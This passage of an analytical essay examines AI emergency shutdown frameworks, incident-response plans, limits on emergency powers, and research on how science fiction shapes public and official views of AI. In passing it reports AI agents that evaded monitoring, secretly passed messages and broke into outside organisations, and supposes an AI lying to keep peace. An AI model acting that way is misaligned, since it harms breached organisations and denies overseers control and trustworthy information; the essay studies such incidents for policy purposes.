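His best point is that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if somebody has reduced the collateral harm beforehand by storing food, securing supplies of medicine and building backup power. He therefore treats this ordinary disaster planning as a way to reduce the risk from AI. An AI might also be deterred from defying its operators if it expected them to be willing to shut it down.

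He cites no evidence about how officials behave, but the claim is plausible, and the arithmetic supports it. In the earlier example, a shutdown that killed 2,000 people would be expected to save as many lives as it took if the chance of catastrophe was 0.4 per cent. If backup supplies reduced the deaths to 200, that threshold would fall to 0.04 per cent. But officials who find shutdowns easier to order will order more of them. If they acted on ten times as many false alarms, needless shutdowns would kill as many people as before.

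Gruetzemacher says that automatic circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures because a false alarm would be catastrophic. But he suggests in a footnote that a Class 2 shutdown might have to go ahead by default if nobody can reach the people in charge of the infrastructure. The bomb under the Wildfire laboratory in *The Andromeda Strain* is also set to go off by default, and it nearly does so after the danger has passed. Any such default would need a way to tell whether officials had lost contact because of an AI or because of something else, such as a storm.

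By design, the framework does not cover how to detect or verify an incident. It also barely covers international cooperation, which he counts among its main limitations. Detection was the weakest part of the real responses, since Hugging Face noticed the attack on it before OpenAI did, and OpenAI took weeks to find the breach in Australia.

### The first 72 hours

Another proposal, an early draft offered for criticism, covers the first three days after an AI company notices something strange, such as a model that seems to have written a new hacking tool and evaded monitoring. Under the proposal, the company's incident team should first preserve the evidence by saving the logs, recording exactly which model and test were involved, and limiting who can touch this evidence. The team should also pause access to the model where possible and write down what happened separately from what anyone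 thinks it means.

The company has the best access to the evidence, but also the strongest reasons to settle on a comforting explanation. For example, the model might have repeated something from its training data, the tool might not work outside the test, or the logs might be faulty. Investigators should rank such explanations, say how confident they are in each, and record disagreements. An outside evaluator with secure access then checks the company's account.

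As more becomes known, more experts assess how far the problem could spread, while government officials decide what to do about it. The author insists on keeping these roles apart, because an expert can estimate the effects of suspending a widely used model but has no special authority to decide who should bear them. By the third day, rumours are likely, so the company and officials tell the public who is investigating and when to expect more information, and give the technical details only to people who need them. If the incident seems to involve another country, they contact its government through an agreed channel before blaming anyone in public.

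OpenAI's accidental wiping of the message board supports putting evidence first. Other parts of the plan fit the Medicare case less well. The plan includes an early check on whether dangerous information has reached an outsider, but it leaves decisions about warning others until officials are involved. An organisation that an agent has already broken into needs to be told on the first day, even if the message contains little more than the time of the intrusion and the name of the system. The plan's three days also begin only when somebody notices, which took weeks in the Medicare case.

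### Who may declare an emergency

Both plans assume that some official has the authority to act. In October, the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, warned against giving officials, especially state governors, too much authority. Many states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and define a disaster broadly enough to include almost anything "man-made" that threatens life or property. Once a governor has declared an emergency, these laws may allow the governor to suspend other laws, limit movement and seize private property.

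Cato proposes limiting these powers before anyone needs them. A governor could act only on objective findings, preferably from technical experts independent of the company concerned, and not on public anxiety or a company's unexamined warning. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list which powers apply to AI. Cato points to the pandemic, when several states limited their governors' powers only after the governors had used them. By then, it argues, the question had become partisan.

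The case for speed, as Gruetzemacher notes, is that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. His circuit breakers would trip before any committee met. Cato could accept much of this, since a threshold written in advance is a fairly objective trigger. It also says that none of its reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a real crisis.

But the requirement for independent findings might do that. METR and Redwood's investigators published their account of the attack on Hugging Face on 26 August, more than six weeks after it began. A governor who had to wait for an independent account would have missed the whole event. A legislature could instead let a governor act for, say, three days on a company's warning alone, and require an independent finding for anything longer. It would also have to pay for a group of experts who were ready to start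 immediately.

Cato and Gruetzemacher would still disagree about what should happen if nobody decides anything. Cato would have an emergency measure end unless legislators vote to keep it. Gruetzemacher would keep a measure against a hostile AI in place until somebody has verified that the AI is gone, which could take much longer than 14 days. Cato's default is safer if the bigger danger is a governor who is reluctant to give up the new powers, and Gruetzemacher's is safer if it is an AI waiting for the network to come back. Nobody has seen the second danger outside fiction, whereas American courts and voters have already had to restrain governors. That is a good reason to prefer Cato's default for incidents like those of 2026, but a weaker one for Class 2, where ending the shutdown early could mean that the harm it caused was for nothing.

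### What the stories leave out and what they get right

Nobody in these events had a job like Ethan Hunt's in *The Final Reckoning*. On-call staff, company leaders, outside investigators, a team checking an inbox and a parliamentary committee each handled part of the response. Anthropic also had to tell investors, in a share prospectus, about a delay it hadn't yet announced in an essay. Stories rarely include a duty to notify anyone, and they usually treat committees as obstacles. In Australia, though, the public learned who had known what, and when, from emails and a hearing.

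The consequences were also less visible than in the stories. No deaths have been reported. The companies that paused lost some time against their competitors, while outsiders had to investigate intrusions they hadn't caused, as Services Australia's analysts did through the night. Stopping a test sets back the company running it, but much of the harm from continuing falls on other people. The fleet in "The Cold Equations" has the same incentive when it saves money by not searching its ships. That incentive seems to explain the reluctance to stop better than malice would.

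Films have to end somewhere and tend to end when the machine stops, but the real emergency also had no clear end. OpenAI resumed training before outsiders had checked all its repairs, its review of old runs goes back to November 2025, and Anthropic will decide in January whether its own delay has been long enough.

Fiction is more helpful on authority. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's emergency shutdown system goes unused while people argue about whether their evidence is good enough. The people on call at OpenAI who advised against stopping the test after the June security alert may well have had the power to stop it, but they apparently had no rule that agents secretly passing messages was a reason to do so.

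Stories are also good at showing why sensible people hesitate. OpenBrain's committee knows that its rival is two months behind, and Eleanor knows that she could lose the project if she reports SIGMA's discovery. Readers can see that these people are making a mistake, partly because the writer has told them things the characters don't know. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had to judge the June alert while the test was running, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

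## Surveys and experiments on what stories do to audiences

An article in an American law review argues that films about rebellious machines, which the public had been watching for decades before anyone seriously proposed pausing AI development, have distorted the debate over such proposals. The films encourage audiences to think badly of AI, the article argues, and so make pauses, moratoria and licensing look more attractive than they should. It adds that a pause may be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer whatever rule is already in force, and that licensing may hold back innovation. It concludes that officials should allow for the influence of science fiction before they adopt any of these measures.

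Even if films change people's attitudes, it is hard to show that the change is a distortion, because that depends on how much fear of AI is reasonable. Someone who came to favour a pause after reading about the attack on Hugging Face might have done so even without seeing *The Terminator*.

### The "killer robots" survey

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested a similar claim about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Young and Carpenter say they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half the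 sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half answered afterwards, so only the first half had films freshly in mind when they gave their views. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found much the same in an earlier survey, in which support for the campaign didn't change when she used its real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, instead of a neutral description. She thinks the name does affect how journalists cover the campaign. (What campaigners and officials say about such films is a matter for the next section.)

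The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction, who were more likely to oppose the weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans are mainly afraid of the weapons themselves. That may be right, though people don't always know where their opinions came from.

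The survey tests the campaigners' language better than it tests the law review's argument. Answering a question about a film is a much weaker experience than watching it, and most people in both halves of the sample had presumably seen such films already. The result suggests that a reminder of the films doesn't change most people's views, but it can't show what those views would be if the films didn't exist.

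The survey could also have missed a small effect. If about half of each group opposed the weapons, a comparison between two groups of 500 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a three-point shift could easily go unnoticed. The result for devoted fans is even less certain. If they made up a tenth of the sample, the researchers were comparing two groups of about 50, with a margin of about 20 points.

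### Why fans may differ anyway

The link between watching science fiction and opposing autonomous weapons doesn't show that one causes the other, because people who already distrust technology may choose films that fit their views. Suppose films have no effect, and 300 people in a sample of 1,000 distrust technology. Of these, 80 per cent oppose autonomous weapons and 40 per cent watch a lot of science fiction. Among the other 700, 50 per cent oppose the weapons and 20 per cent watch a lot of science fiction. Then 64 per cent of heavy viewers would oppose the weapons, compared with 57 per cent of everyone else. Researchers can correct for distrust of technology if they have measured it, but not for differences they haven't thought of.

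Fans who answered the film questions first reacted more strongly, which is better evidence because the researchers chose the order of the questions. It suggests that fans connect the films with the weapons. But a fan who had always disliked the weapons for other reasons might react the same way.

In several other surveys, science-fiction viewers were more favourable to new technology, including AI and gene editing. In one survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing technology to upload human minds to computers, even though the series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds held prisoner as servants, much like the copies in "Lena". These results are also correlations, so they don't prove that films create enthusiasm any more than the killer-robot survey proves that films create fear.

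### Rebels on a slider

To find out what a story does to people, researchers have to control who sees it. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, the political scientists Jones and Paris (2018) ran three such experiments on dystopian fiction. In the first, some American adults read passages and watched film scenes from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel government. Others did the same with *Divergent*, a similar series. A control group saw neither and only answered the study's questions.

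The participants then rated how justifiable various actions are "if a government is perceived as unjust", using a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The second and third experiments repeated the *Hunger Games* part with students. The average ratings for the two most violent actions were:

| Comparison | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| Adults: no story, then *The Hunger Games* | 12 and 20 | 13 and 22 |
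| Adults: no story, then *Divergent* | 12 and 18 | 13 and 24 |
| Second experiment: no story, then *The Hunger Games* | 24 and 31 | 22 and 31 |
| Third experiment: no story, then *The Hunger Games* | 25 and 30 | 24 and 29 |
| Third experiment: real news, then *The Hunger Games* | 23 and 30 | 23 and 29 |

In the second experiment, another group watched equally violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which are about car chases rather than politics. Their ratings didn't rise in the same way, so excitement alone can't explain the effect. In the third, Jones and Paris compared the fiction with real news reports of Thai police using tear gas and water cannon against protesters.

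*How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, an essay for general readers in The Critical Flame, says that people in the first experiment who had seen the fiction were "8 percentage points more likely" to say that radical acts could be justifiable. The 8 points are a difference between average positions on the slider, though they are easy to misread as 8 per cent more people. An average of 22 is still much closer to "never" than to "always", and the difference could have arisen because everybody moved a little or because a few people moved a lot.

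The essay also suggests that people may learn more about politics from fiction than from news, but the evidence is weaker. In the third experiment, the *Hunger Games* group differed by only about five points from the control group, which had seen nothing, and that could be chance. The gap between fiction and news was wider partly because the news group gave slightly lower ratings than the control group, perhaps because watching police break up a real protest put some of them off. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which count a change only in the predicted direction and so require a smaller difference for significance. Even so, the basic effect looks real. Across all three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the average rating of armed rebellion from 20 to 27, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

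The stories seem to have changed what participants thought they could do to an unjust government, but the participants' trust in politicians didn't fall. A thriller about a dangerous AI could work similarly. Its viewers might think a catastrophe no more likely than before, yet need less evidence before approving of drastic action. In the break-even calculation, their estimate of *p* would stay the same, but their threshold for acting would fall.

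This is a guess, because the heroes of *The Hunger Games* rebel against people with power, whereas in *Fail-Safe* and *The Final Reckoning* a president decides what to destroy. Viewers who warm to rebels may not feel the same about officials.

Jones and Paris caution that the lessons people take from a story may not last, and that people don't necessarily act on them. J. M. Berger, who studies extremism, argues that only a handful of the vast number of radical dystopian works can be said to have influenced political outcomes.

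### Two weeks after the film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested whether a film's effect would last. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, the film about the thief and his robot carer, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a man who says he has invented a time machine. The students answered questions about elder-care robots straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

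Participants who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. They averaged a full point higher on a five-point scale, and almost all of the difference remained after two weeks. But their willingness to use one was only 0.16 points higher on average at first, and the sample was so small that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a third of a point lower to two thirds of a point higher.

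Appel and colleagues nevertheless describe an indirect effect on willingness, which they calculate in three steps. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 more points of feeling that the robots fitted the student's own principles and life, and each point of that feeling went with 0.79 more points of willingness. Multiplying the three figures gives

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

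Only the 1.00 figure comes from randomly assigning students to films. The other two are correlations between answers from the same students, and students who already liked robots may have given higher answers to all the questions. If the film did increase willingness by 0.30 through this route, something else must have reduced it, because the total increase was only 0.16. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot could also put people off.

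The experiment is therefore not good evidence that a film about a friendly robot makes people want one. The researchers also didn't ask whether Frank was right to wipe the robot's memory, a question more relevant to Finch and the Machine.

A story's setting seems to affect how much of its information readers apply to the real world. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by other researchers in which readers used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from more ordinary stories. A distant-galaxy setting like Vernor Vinge's may give readers some protection against taking his technology as fact. A scenario like *AI 2027*, with familiar institutions and dates a few months away, offers less of that protection.

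### What people can picture

A film might also affect which futures people can imagine, whether or not they believe in them. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22, before ChatGPT and similar tools arrived, and 30 in 2024–25, after they had. None was studying science or technology, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

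The students found bad futures easy to imagine. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and about a third used a film as shorthand, trusting the interviewer to fill in the rest. One answered only, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare and education but little about how anyone would live. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and worry that people who can't picture a good future will find it harder to argue for one.

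Most students didn't expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might occur. This partly supports earlier British research by Jenny Kitzinger, who found that most people don't treat science-fiction films as simple forecasts. It also complicates the law review's argument, because a film can influence what people expect even when they know it is exaggerated.

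Vicsek and Pinter attribute the gap to a shortage of stories about good futures, but interviews with no comparison group can't establish the cause. Happiness may be harder to describe than disaster, as Le Guin's narrator finds with Omelas. Researchers could test the explanation better by giving some students a detailed story about a good future with AI before the interviews, then checking whether those students described such a future more fully than the others.

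### Putting people into the future

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose experiments that put people in a simulated future and measure what they do there, rather than how a story affects them. Researchers change one feature of that future at a time and assign people at random, which shows which features affect behaviour. The aim is to learn how people will react to a technology before it is too widespread to change.

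The simplest experiments give people a written description of a scenario. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world looked at pictures of unavoidable crashes and chose whom a self-driving car should spare, making more than 40 million decisions. Other researchers have used virtual reality, or robot "bosses" that a hidden person controlled. In related work, people wanted self-driving cars in general to save as many lives as possible but preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers. Similarly, people might approve of a rule allowing emergency shutdowns until they learn that their own hospital would lose power.

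Rahwan and colleagues admit that such experiments may predict the future badly, for three reasons:

- People today may not behave like people who have lived with the technology for years. Even in familiar situations, people often predict their own feelings wrongly.
- The technology may turn out differently. Twenty years ago, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to improve the human mind, which is not how the field developed.
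- Society may change. The pandemic, for instance, made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

More realistic simulations help only with the first of these problems, but they also help limit the influence of old films on the results. People who get few details may fill the gaps from science fiction they know, so a one-sentence question about "a rogue AI" may measure how they feel about Skynet.

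To limit the other two problems, Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, and effects that appear during an experiment. They advise against directly testing the AI possibilities that would change civilisation most, and suggest testing narrower uses, such as deciding which patients to treat first. They also warn researchers not to give officials a false sense of precision.

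### A shutdown experiment

By these standards, the decision that OpenAI's staff faced in June 2026 is a good subject for an experiment, unlike the end of the world. Suppose participants play on-call staff at an AI company. They get an alert that agents in a test are leaving messages for one another, and they can stop the test or let it run. Stopping it takes £10 from a pool of bonus money that belongs to other participants. Letting it run costs the pool £50 if the agents are breaking into another company, and nothing if they aren't. Stopping always prevents the break-in, so the break-even probability of a break-in is 10/50, or 20 per cent.

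The researchers would assign participants at random to one of three levels of certainty:

| Chance that a break-in is under way | Average loss if the test runs | Loss if they stop it | Better choice for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £50 | £10 | Stop |
| 30% | £15 | £10 | Stop |
| 10% | £5 | £10 | Let it run |

Doubt about the threat can't explain why someone lets the test run when a break-in is certain. They may have misunderstood the rules or dislike taking money from strangers. Comparing the group facing a certain break-in with the 30 per cent group would show how much doubt alone makes people hesitate when stopping is still the better choice.

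The same experiment could also test the effect of fiction. First, a third of the people at each level of certainty would read a story in which an engineer shuts down a system and then learns that the threat was real. Another third would read the same story without its last page and, like the audience of *A House of Dynamite*, never find out whether the threat was real. The rest would read something unrelated. If the full story makes people too ready to trust an alarm, its readers will stop the test more often even at 10 per cent, and the pool will lose money. If it only gives them the confidence to act when they should, they will stop the test more often at 30 per cent but not at 10.

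To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points between two of the nine groups, the researchers would need about 600 people in each, or roughly 5,500 altogether. That is almost 100 times as many as watched a film in Appel and colleagues' study.

A later version could let participants pay a small amount to check the alert first, or it could take the £10 from whoever stops the test. The second change would give participants the same incentive to carry on that a real company has.

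Researchers could also ask afterwards about public policy. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes a survey that asked each person whether they would support extreme measures, including martial law, against one type of danger, such as nuclear war or unregulated AI. The survey wasn't about fiction, but its questions would suit this experiment. Nearly a third of respondents believed that the world would end in their lifetime. Participants who believe this might treat alarms differently, so researchers should ask about it, but only at the end. Asking earlier could affect a decision minutes later, as the film questions seem to have done for science-fiction fans.

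The experiment would show more about how stories change the way people use uncertain evidence than about how many people would order a real shutdown, because losing £50 of other people's money is much less serious than cutting power to a hospital.

### Missing evidence

None of these researchers showed people a story about guarding a confined machine or deciding whether to shut one down, though others may have. The experiments on rebellion and robot carers can't show whether *Ex Machina* makes people more suspicious of a machine that asks for help, or whether "Matryoshka Faraday Box" makes them more willing to listen to one.

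They also can't show whether thrillers make cautious officials look foolish. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing two groups the same film, with the early scenes that prove the threat is real removed from one group's copy. Both groups would then judge an official who wants to wait for more evidence. If the group that saw the proof thought him cowardly and the other group thought him careful, the difference would come from the film's structure, since he says the same things in both versions.

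The law review's argument needs a different kind of evidence, because it concerns films that people have seen over many years. Researchers can't keep a control group from watching films like *The Terminator*, but they could survey the same people repeatedly, before and after they happened to see new films. This would at least show whether the attitude or the viewing came first.

The participants in these studies were students or members of the public, few of whom will ever have to decide whether to stop an AI system. On-call engineers and emergency officials would be better participants, but there are so few of them that an experiment could detect only large effects, and many have probably read about Hugging Face by now.

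## Fiction in government: documented cases and commissioned stories

People who believe that fiction influences governments rely on a few famous cases, because no randomized experiment has tested whether films change presidents' decisions. The evidence for these cases varies a lot in strength. An official's mention of a film shows only that he knows it. To show that the film mattered, a historian needs some reason to think that the official would have decided differently, or later, without it.

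### WarGames and the directive

In the film *WarGames* (1983), the US Air Force discovers in a drill that many missile crews won't turn their launch keys, and gives their job to a computer. A teenager looking for new games accidentally dials into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer can't distinguish the game from a real war and prepares to launch the missiles.

President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983, the weekend it opened. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan described the plot at a meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after that exchange, following many memos, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of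 government telecommunications and computers.

The first half of this account is well supported. Lou Cannon's 1991 biography also describes Reagan retelling the plot to members of Congress. The claim that his question led to the directive rests mainly on Kaplan, and later accounts tend to repeat him. /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* credits his article, and the Modern War Institute at West Point summarises a talk he gave to cadets, so neither is independent evidence for the claim.

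Experts had worried about the problem for more than a decade before Reagan asked. One of them, the RAND engineer Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. *WarGames* carried an existing warning to a president who might not have read it in a report. The directive also took over the work of committees that President Carter had set up in 1977 to protect government communications.

The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a version of the directive in an official archive, has a catalogue date of 1 September 1983. If that date is right, officials had a 12-page text within three months of the film's release. They may have worked quickly because the president was interested, or they may have begun before he took an interest.

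The film's most likely effect was to speed up the directive. If officials had a 25 per cent chance of producing such a directive in any given year without the film, they would have taken four years on average, and the film would have saved them nearly three. That would be a real achievement, though smaller than the headline of New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) suggests.

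The film had no visible effect on policy about AI. According to an extract from Kaplan's book on the Barnes & Noble website, the directive was written out of concern that foreign spies, terrorists and criminals could get into government machines. It addressed the part of the plot about the teenager, but not the part about the computer that can't recognise a game. Many members of Congress disliked giving the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, so large a role in civilian computing, and Congress moved that work elsewhere in a 1987 law.

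Reagan also watched *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war, before it was broadcast to an audience of 100 million in November 1983. The cyber policy scholar Sean Lawson writes in *The Day After 2* (2026) that Reagan claimed in his diary that the film helped change his views on nuclear war. The entry Reagan wrote after watching it is less clear. He wrote that the film left him greatly depressed, and that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He already held both views, and a campaigner for disarmament could have watched the same film and concluded only that nuclear war must be prevented.

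### Asimov in the European Parliament

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics by 396 votes to 123. It begins with references to Frankenstein's monster, the Golem and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Later in the resolution, Parliament states that Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. The laws, from a 1942 story, forbid a robot to harm a human being, require it to obey orders unless that would break the first law, and require it to protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

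These lawmakers referred to fiction explicitly, but they did so in the recitals, the introductory part of a resolution, which creates no duties. The resolution as a whole only asked the European Commission to propose a law. Its practical requests concerned matters such as insurance, a register of advanced robots, and who pays when a robot injures somebody. Lawyers would have had to deal with these even without Asimov's stories. An annex asks designers to include kill switches, which are common in science fiction but also in factories.

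Fiction may have had more influence on the most disputed idea, that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, blaming it partly on a view of robots distorted by science fiction. That claim comes from opponents, and the idea may instead have been modelled on companies, which are also legal persons. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 Parliament itself said it wasn't necessary.

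Many of Asimov's robot stories are about the laws going wrong. Parliament placed the duty on people instead of machines, and in doing so arguably understood him better than those who quote the laws as a solution.

### The Entity at Camp David

When President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, the predecessor to *The Final Reckoning*, an AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he would have seen plenty more to worry about.

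Biden was already concerned about AI before he saw the film, so the condition in Reed's joke wasn't met. The White House had met the heads of leading AI companies in May, two months before the film opened. On 21 July, nine days after the American release, it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies and said it was developing an executive order. The film could hardly have led officials to negotiate the commitments and start on the order in nine days.

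The order's contents don't resemble the film either. One of its main provisions required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) criticises this threshold for treating the scale of computing as a measure of danger. The threshold has the same weakness as the seal sensors in *The Andromeda Strain*, but it didn't come from fiction. The officials who chose it needed something a company could count before training a model.

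The film might still have made Biden more willing to sign, or to spend time on the subject. Nothing public shows that it did.

### The vice president's reading

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether America could pause AI development if it began to look dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

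This is good evidence that the scenario reached a very senior official within weeks of publication, which few novels do, but not that it changed his mind. The administration had described AI as a race for American dominance in a January 2025 order, before the scenario came out, and in July it published a plan called *Winning the Race*. The scenario argues that governments should slow down, but a reader already worried about China would have found plenty to confirm that worry in its plot, which includes a Chinese spy, a stolen model and a rival two months behind.

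### Grading the cases

| Work | What officials demonstrably did | What was already under way | Evidence that the decision would have differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Reagan asked whether it could happen, and a review followed | A decade of expert warnings and existing committees | Moderate for timing, weak for the directive's existence |
| *The Day After* | Reagan watched it and wrote about it | His policy of deterrence | Weak |
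| Asimov's laws | Parliament cited them in its text | Legal work on liability for robots | Weak for the practical requests |
| *Dead Reckoning* | Biden watched it, and an aide mentioned it | Meetings with companies, then a draft order | Very weak |
| *AI 2027* | Vance said he had read it | A policy of winning a race | None so far |

Even the first row may overstate fiction's influence because of how people find such cases. Reagan watched more than 350 films as president and signed more than 300 national security directives. Some films and directives were bound to share a subject by chance, and people write about those matches rather than the films he forgot. This objection is weaker for *WarGames* than for the other cases because Reagan asked a general a direct question, which the general then had to answer.

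Better evidence would be a memo rejecting a policy, followed by a screening and a second memo adopting the policy for reasons found in the film. Historians rarely find records like these, but they could look for weaker evidence, such as two governments that received the same advice when only one of their leaders had seen the film.

### Jokes across the table

Charli Carpenter, who later ran the "killer robots" survey with Kevin Young, looked for fiction's influence in a different way in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She interviewed leading figures in the campaign to ban autonomous weapons and observed them at its main events. If films drive policy at all, they should do so in this campaign, whose name sounds like a film title.

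The campaigners had come to the issue through law, ethics and earlier work on other weapons, and few credited fiction with moving them. Carpenter writes in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of the science-fiction framing came from journalists and independent bloggers. But the campaigners used it too. In 2014, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a post titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

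People who lobby governments have a reason to say that law, rather than *The Terminator*, motivated them. Carpenter could partly check this because she attended the events and could compare what they told her with how they talked to one another and to their opponents.

There she noticed an effect that the famous cases don't include. Campaigners, military lawyers and roboticists who disagreed about nearly everything had seen the same films and series, and they joked about them. According to Carpenter, the silliness calmed arguments that might otherwise have turned hostile, and made the two sides feel they belonged to the same nerdy group. A joke about Cylons, the robots of *Battlestar Galactica*, doesn't change anybody's position on a treaty, but it may keep opponents talking. It could also shut out a diplomat who has never seen the series, so the benefit probably depends on who is taking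 part.

### Stories to order

In November 2018, Arizona State University and the think tank New America started a project to produce better stories about AI for policymakers. The announcement, New America's *Arizona State University and OTI Launch “AI Policy Futures”* (2018), says that everybody keeps recycling the hopes and fears of *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. Ed Finn, one of the project's two directors, said that people who spend all their time watching for killer robots aren't looking for outcomes they might want. The Hewlett Foundation paid for the launch, and the advisers included Cory Doctorow, who criticized "The Cold Equations".

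Andrew Dana Hudson, Finn and Ruth Wylie reported the results in a 2021 article, "What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?" They interviewed technologists, writers and other experts, held a workshop, and analysed almost 100 recent works of science fiction to classify the kinds of AI they depict. Then they commissioned six stories about intelligence and justice. Slate published them, each with a response by an expert on the subject.

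Hudson and colleagues found that neither fiction writers nor policy experts could agree on where a machine's intelligence begins and ends, or how far it acts on its own, which made it hard to say how to govern AI. The same difficulty appears in the European debate about electronic persons. It also arose in the attack on Hugging Face, where a lawyer could reasonably have asked whether hundreds of agents, mostly copies of one model, counted as a single actor.

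The project showed that writers can produce such stories and that experts will engage with them. It didn't test whether reading one helped officials make better decisions. The interviews and the reading also can't show how common any idea is in science fiction as a whole, since the team chose whom to interview and what to read.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces, has also commissioned fiction. Its *Stories from Tomorrow* (2023) is a collection by P. W. Singer and August Cole, who run the consultancy Useful Fiction. The laboratory has also worked with Allen Stroud, a science-fiction novelist who has taught at Coventry University. In one of his stories, people tell an AI to bring peace, but not truth.

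That premise could help a defence official notice a gap in an instruction. An AI with those orders might stop two sides from fighting by lying to both, and this wouldn't break its orders. The AI Security Institute left a similar gap when it didn't tell its agents not to deceive people. A planner who had read Stroud's story might have added the missing instruction, or might still have changed nothing.

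A commissioned story also raises the inquest's question about who designed the situation. The sponsor picks the subject and decides what to publish. A defence laboratory has good reasons to commission a story about how a new system could fail, but less reason to commission one in which the country would have been safer without it. Readers who know who paid for the story can allow for this, but doing so is harder if it reaches them later without the sponsor's name.

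### Changing the plot

Tabletop exercises let players try different decisions and see what happens, whereas a reader of *The Policy* can't make Eleanor let the inspectors in. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies. Each round, they decide what to research, regulate and reveal, and whom to make agreements with. They can do some of this in secret. Facilitators then work out the consequences, partly with dice, and describe the world in which the next round begins.

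Ross Gruetzemacher, who wrote the framework for incidents in which nobody can stop an AI, is one of the game's developers. In 2024 he and three colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between teams made the world less stable, international agreements were common but fragile, and poor cybersecurity could undo a team's lead.

The developers limit the players' freedom by deciding which technologies exist and how dangerous they are, and the facilitators limit it by judging whether a plan works. If the rules reward whoever gets there first, players will race in game after game, and we will learn little more about real governments from 43 games than from one. But unlike readers, players who think a rule is unrealistic can say so before the next round, and a good facilitator will write it down.

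The exercise is better evidence about people than about technology. If experienced officials repeatedly forget to tell their allies about an accident, they may do the same in reality, whether or not the fictional accident was plausible. But the officials know the stakes aren't real, so they may take risks they would never take with real lives. They may also behave more responsibly than usual because their colleagues are watching.

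### Rehearsals at AI companies

By October 2026, AI companies were holding exercises of their own. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately working through the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

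Lawson thinks earlier exercises about cyberattacks followed a similar script. In the early 1990s the RAND Corporation, which had helped invent the modern war game in the 1950s, borrowed the title of *The Day After* for a planning method. In one such exercise, published in 1996, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. Iran and the United States are now at war, and Lawson notes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Later exercises had names like Cyber ShockWave and Cybergeddon. Some were secret, some were broadcast live on television, and some were little more than advertising for security firms.

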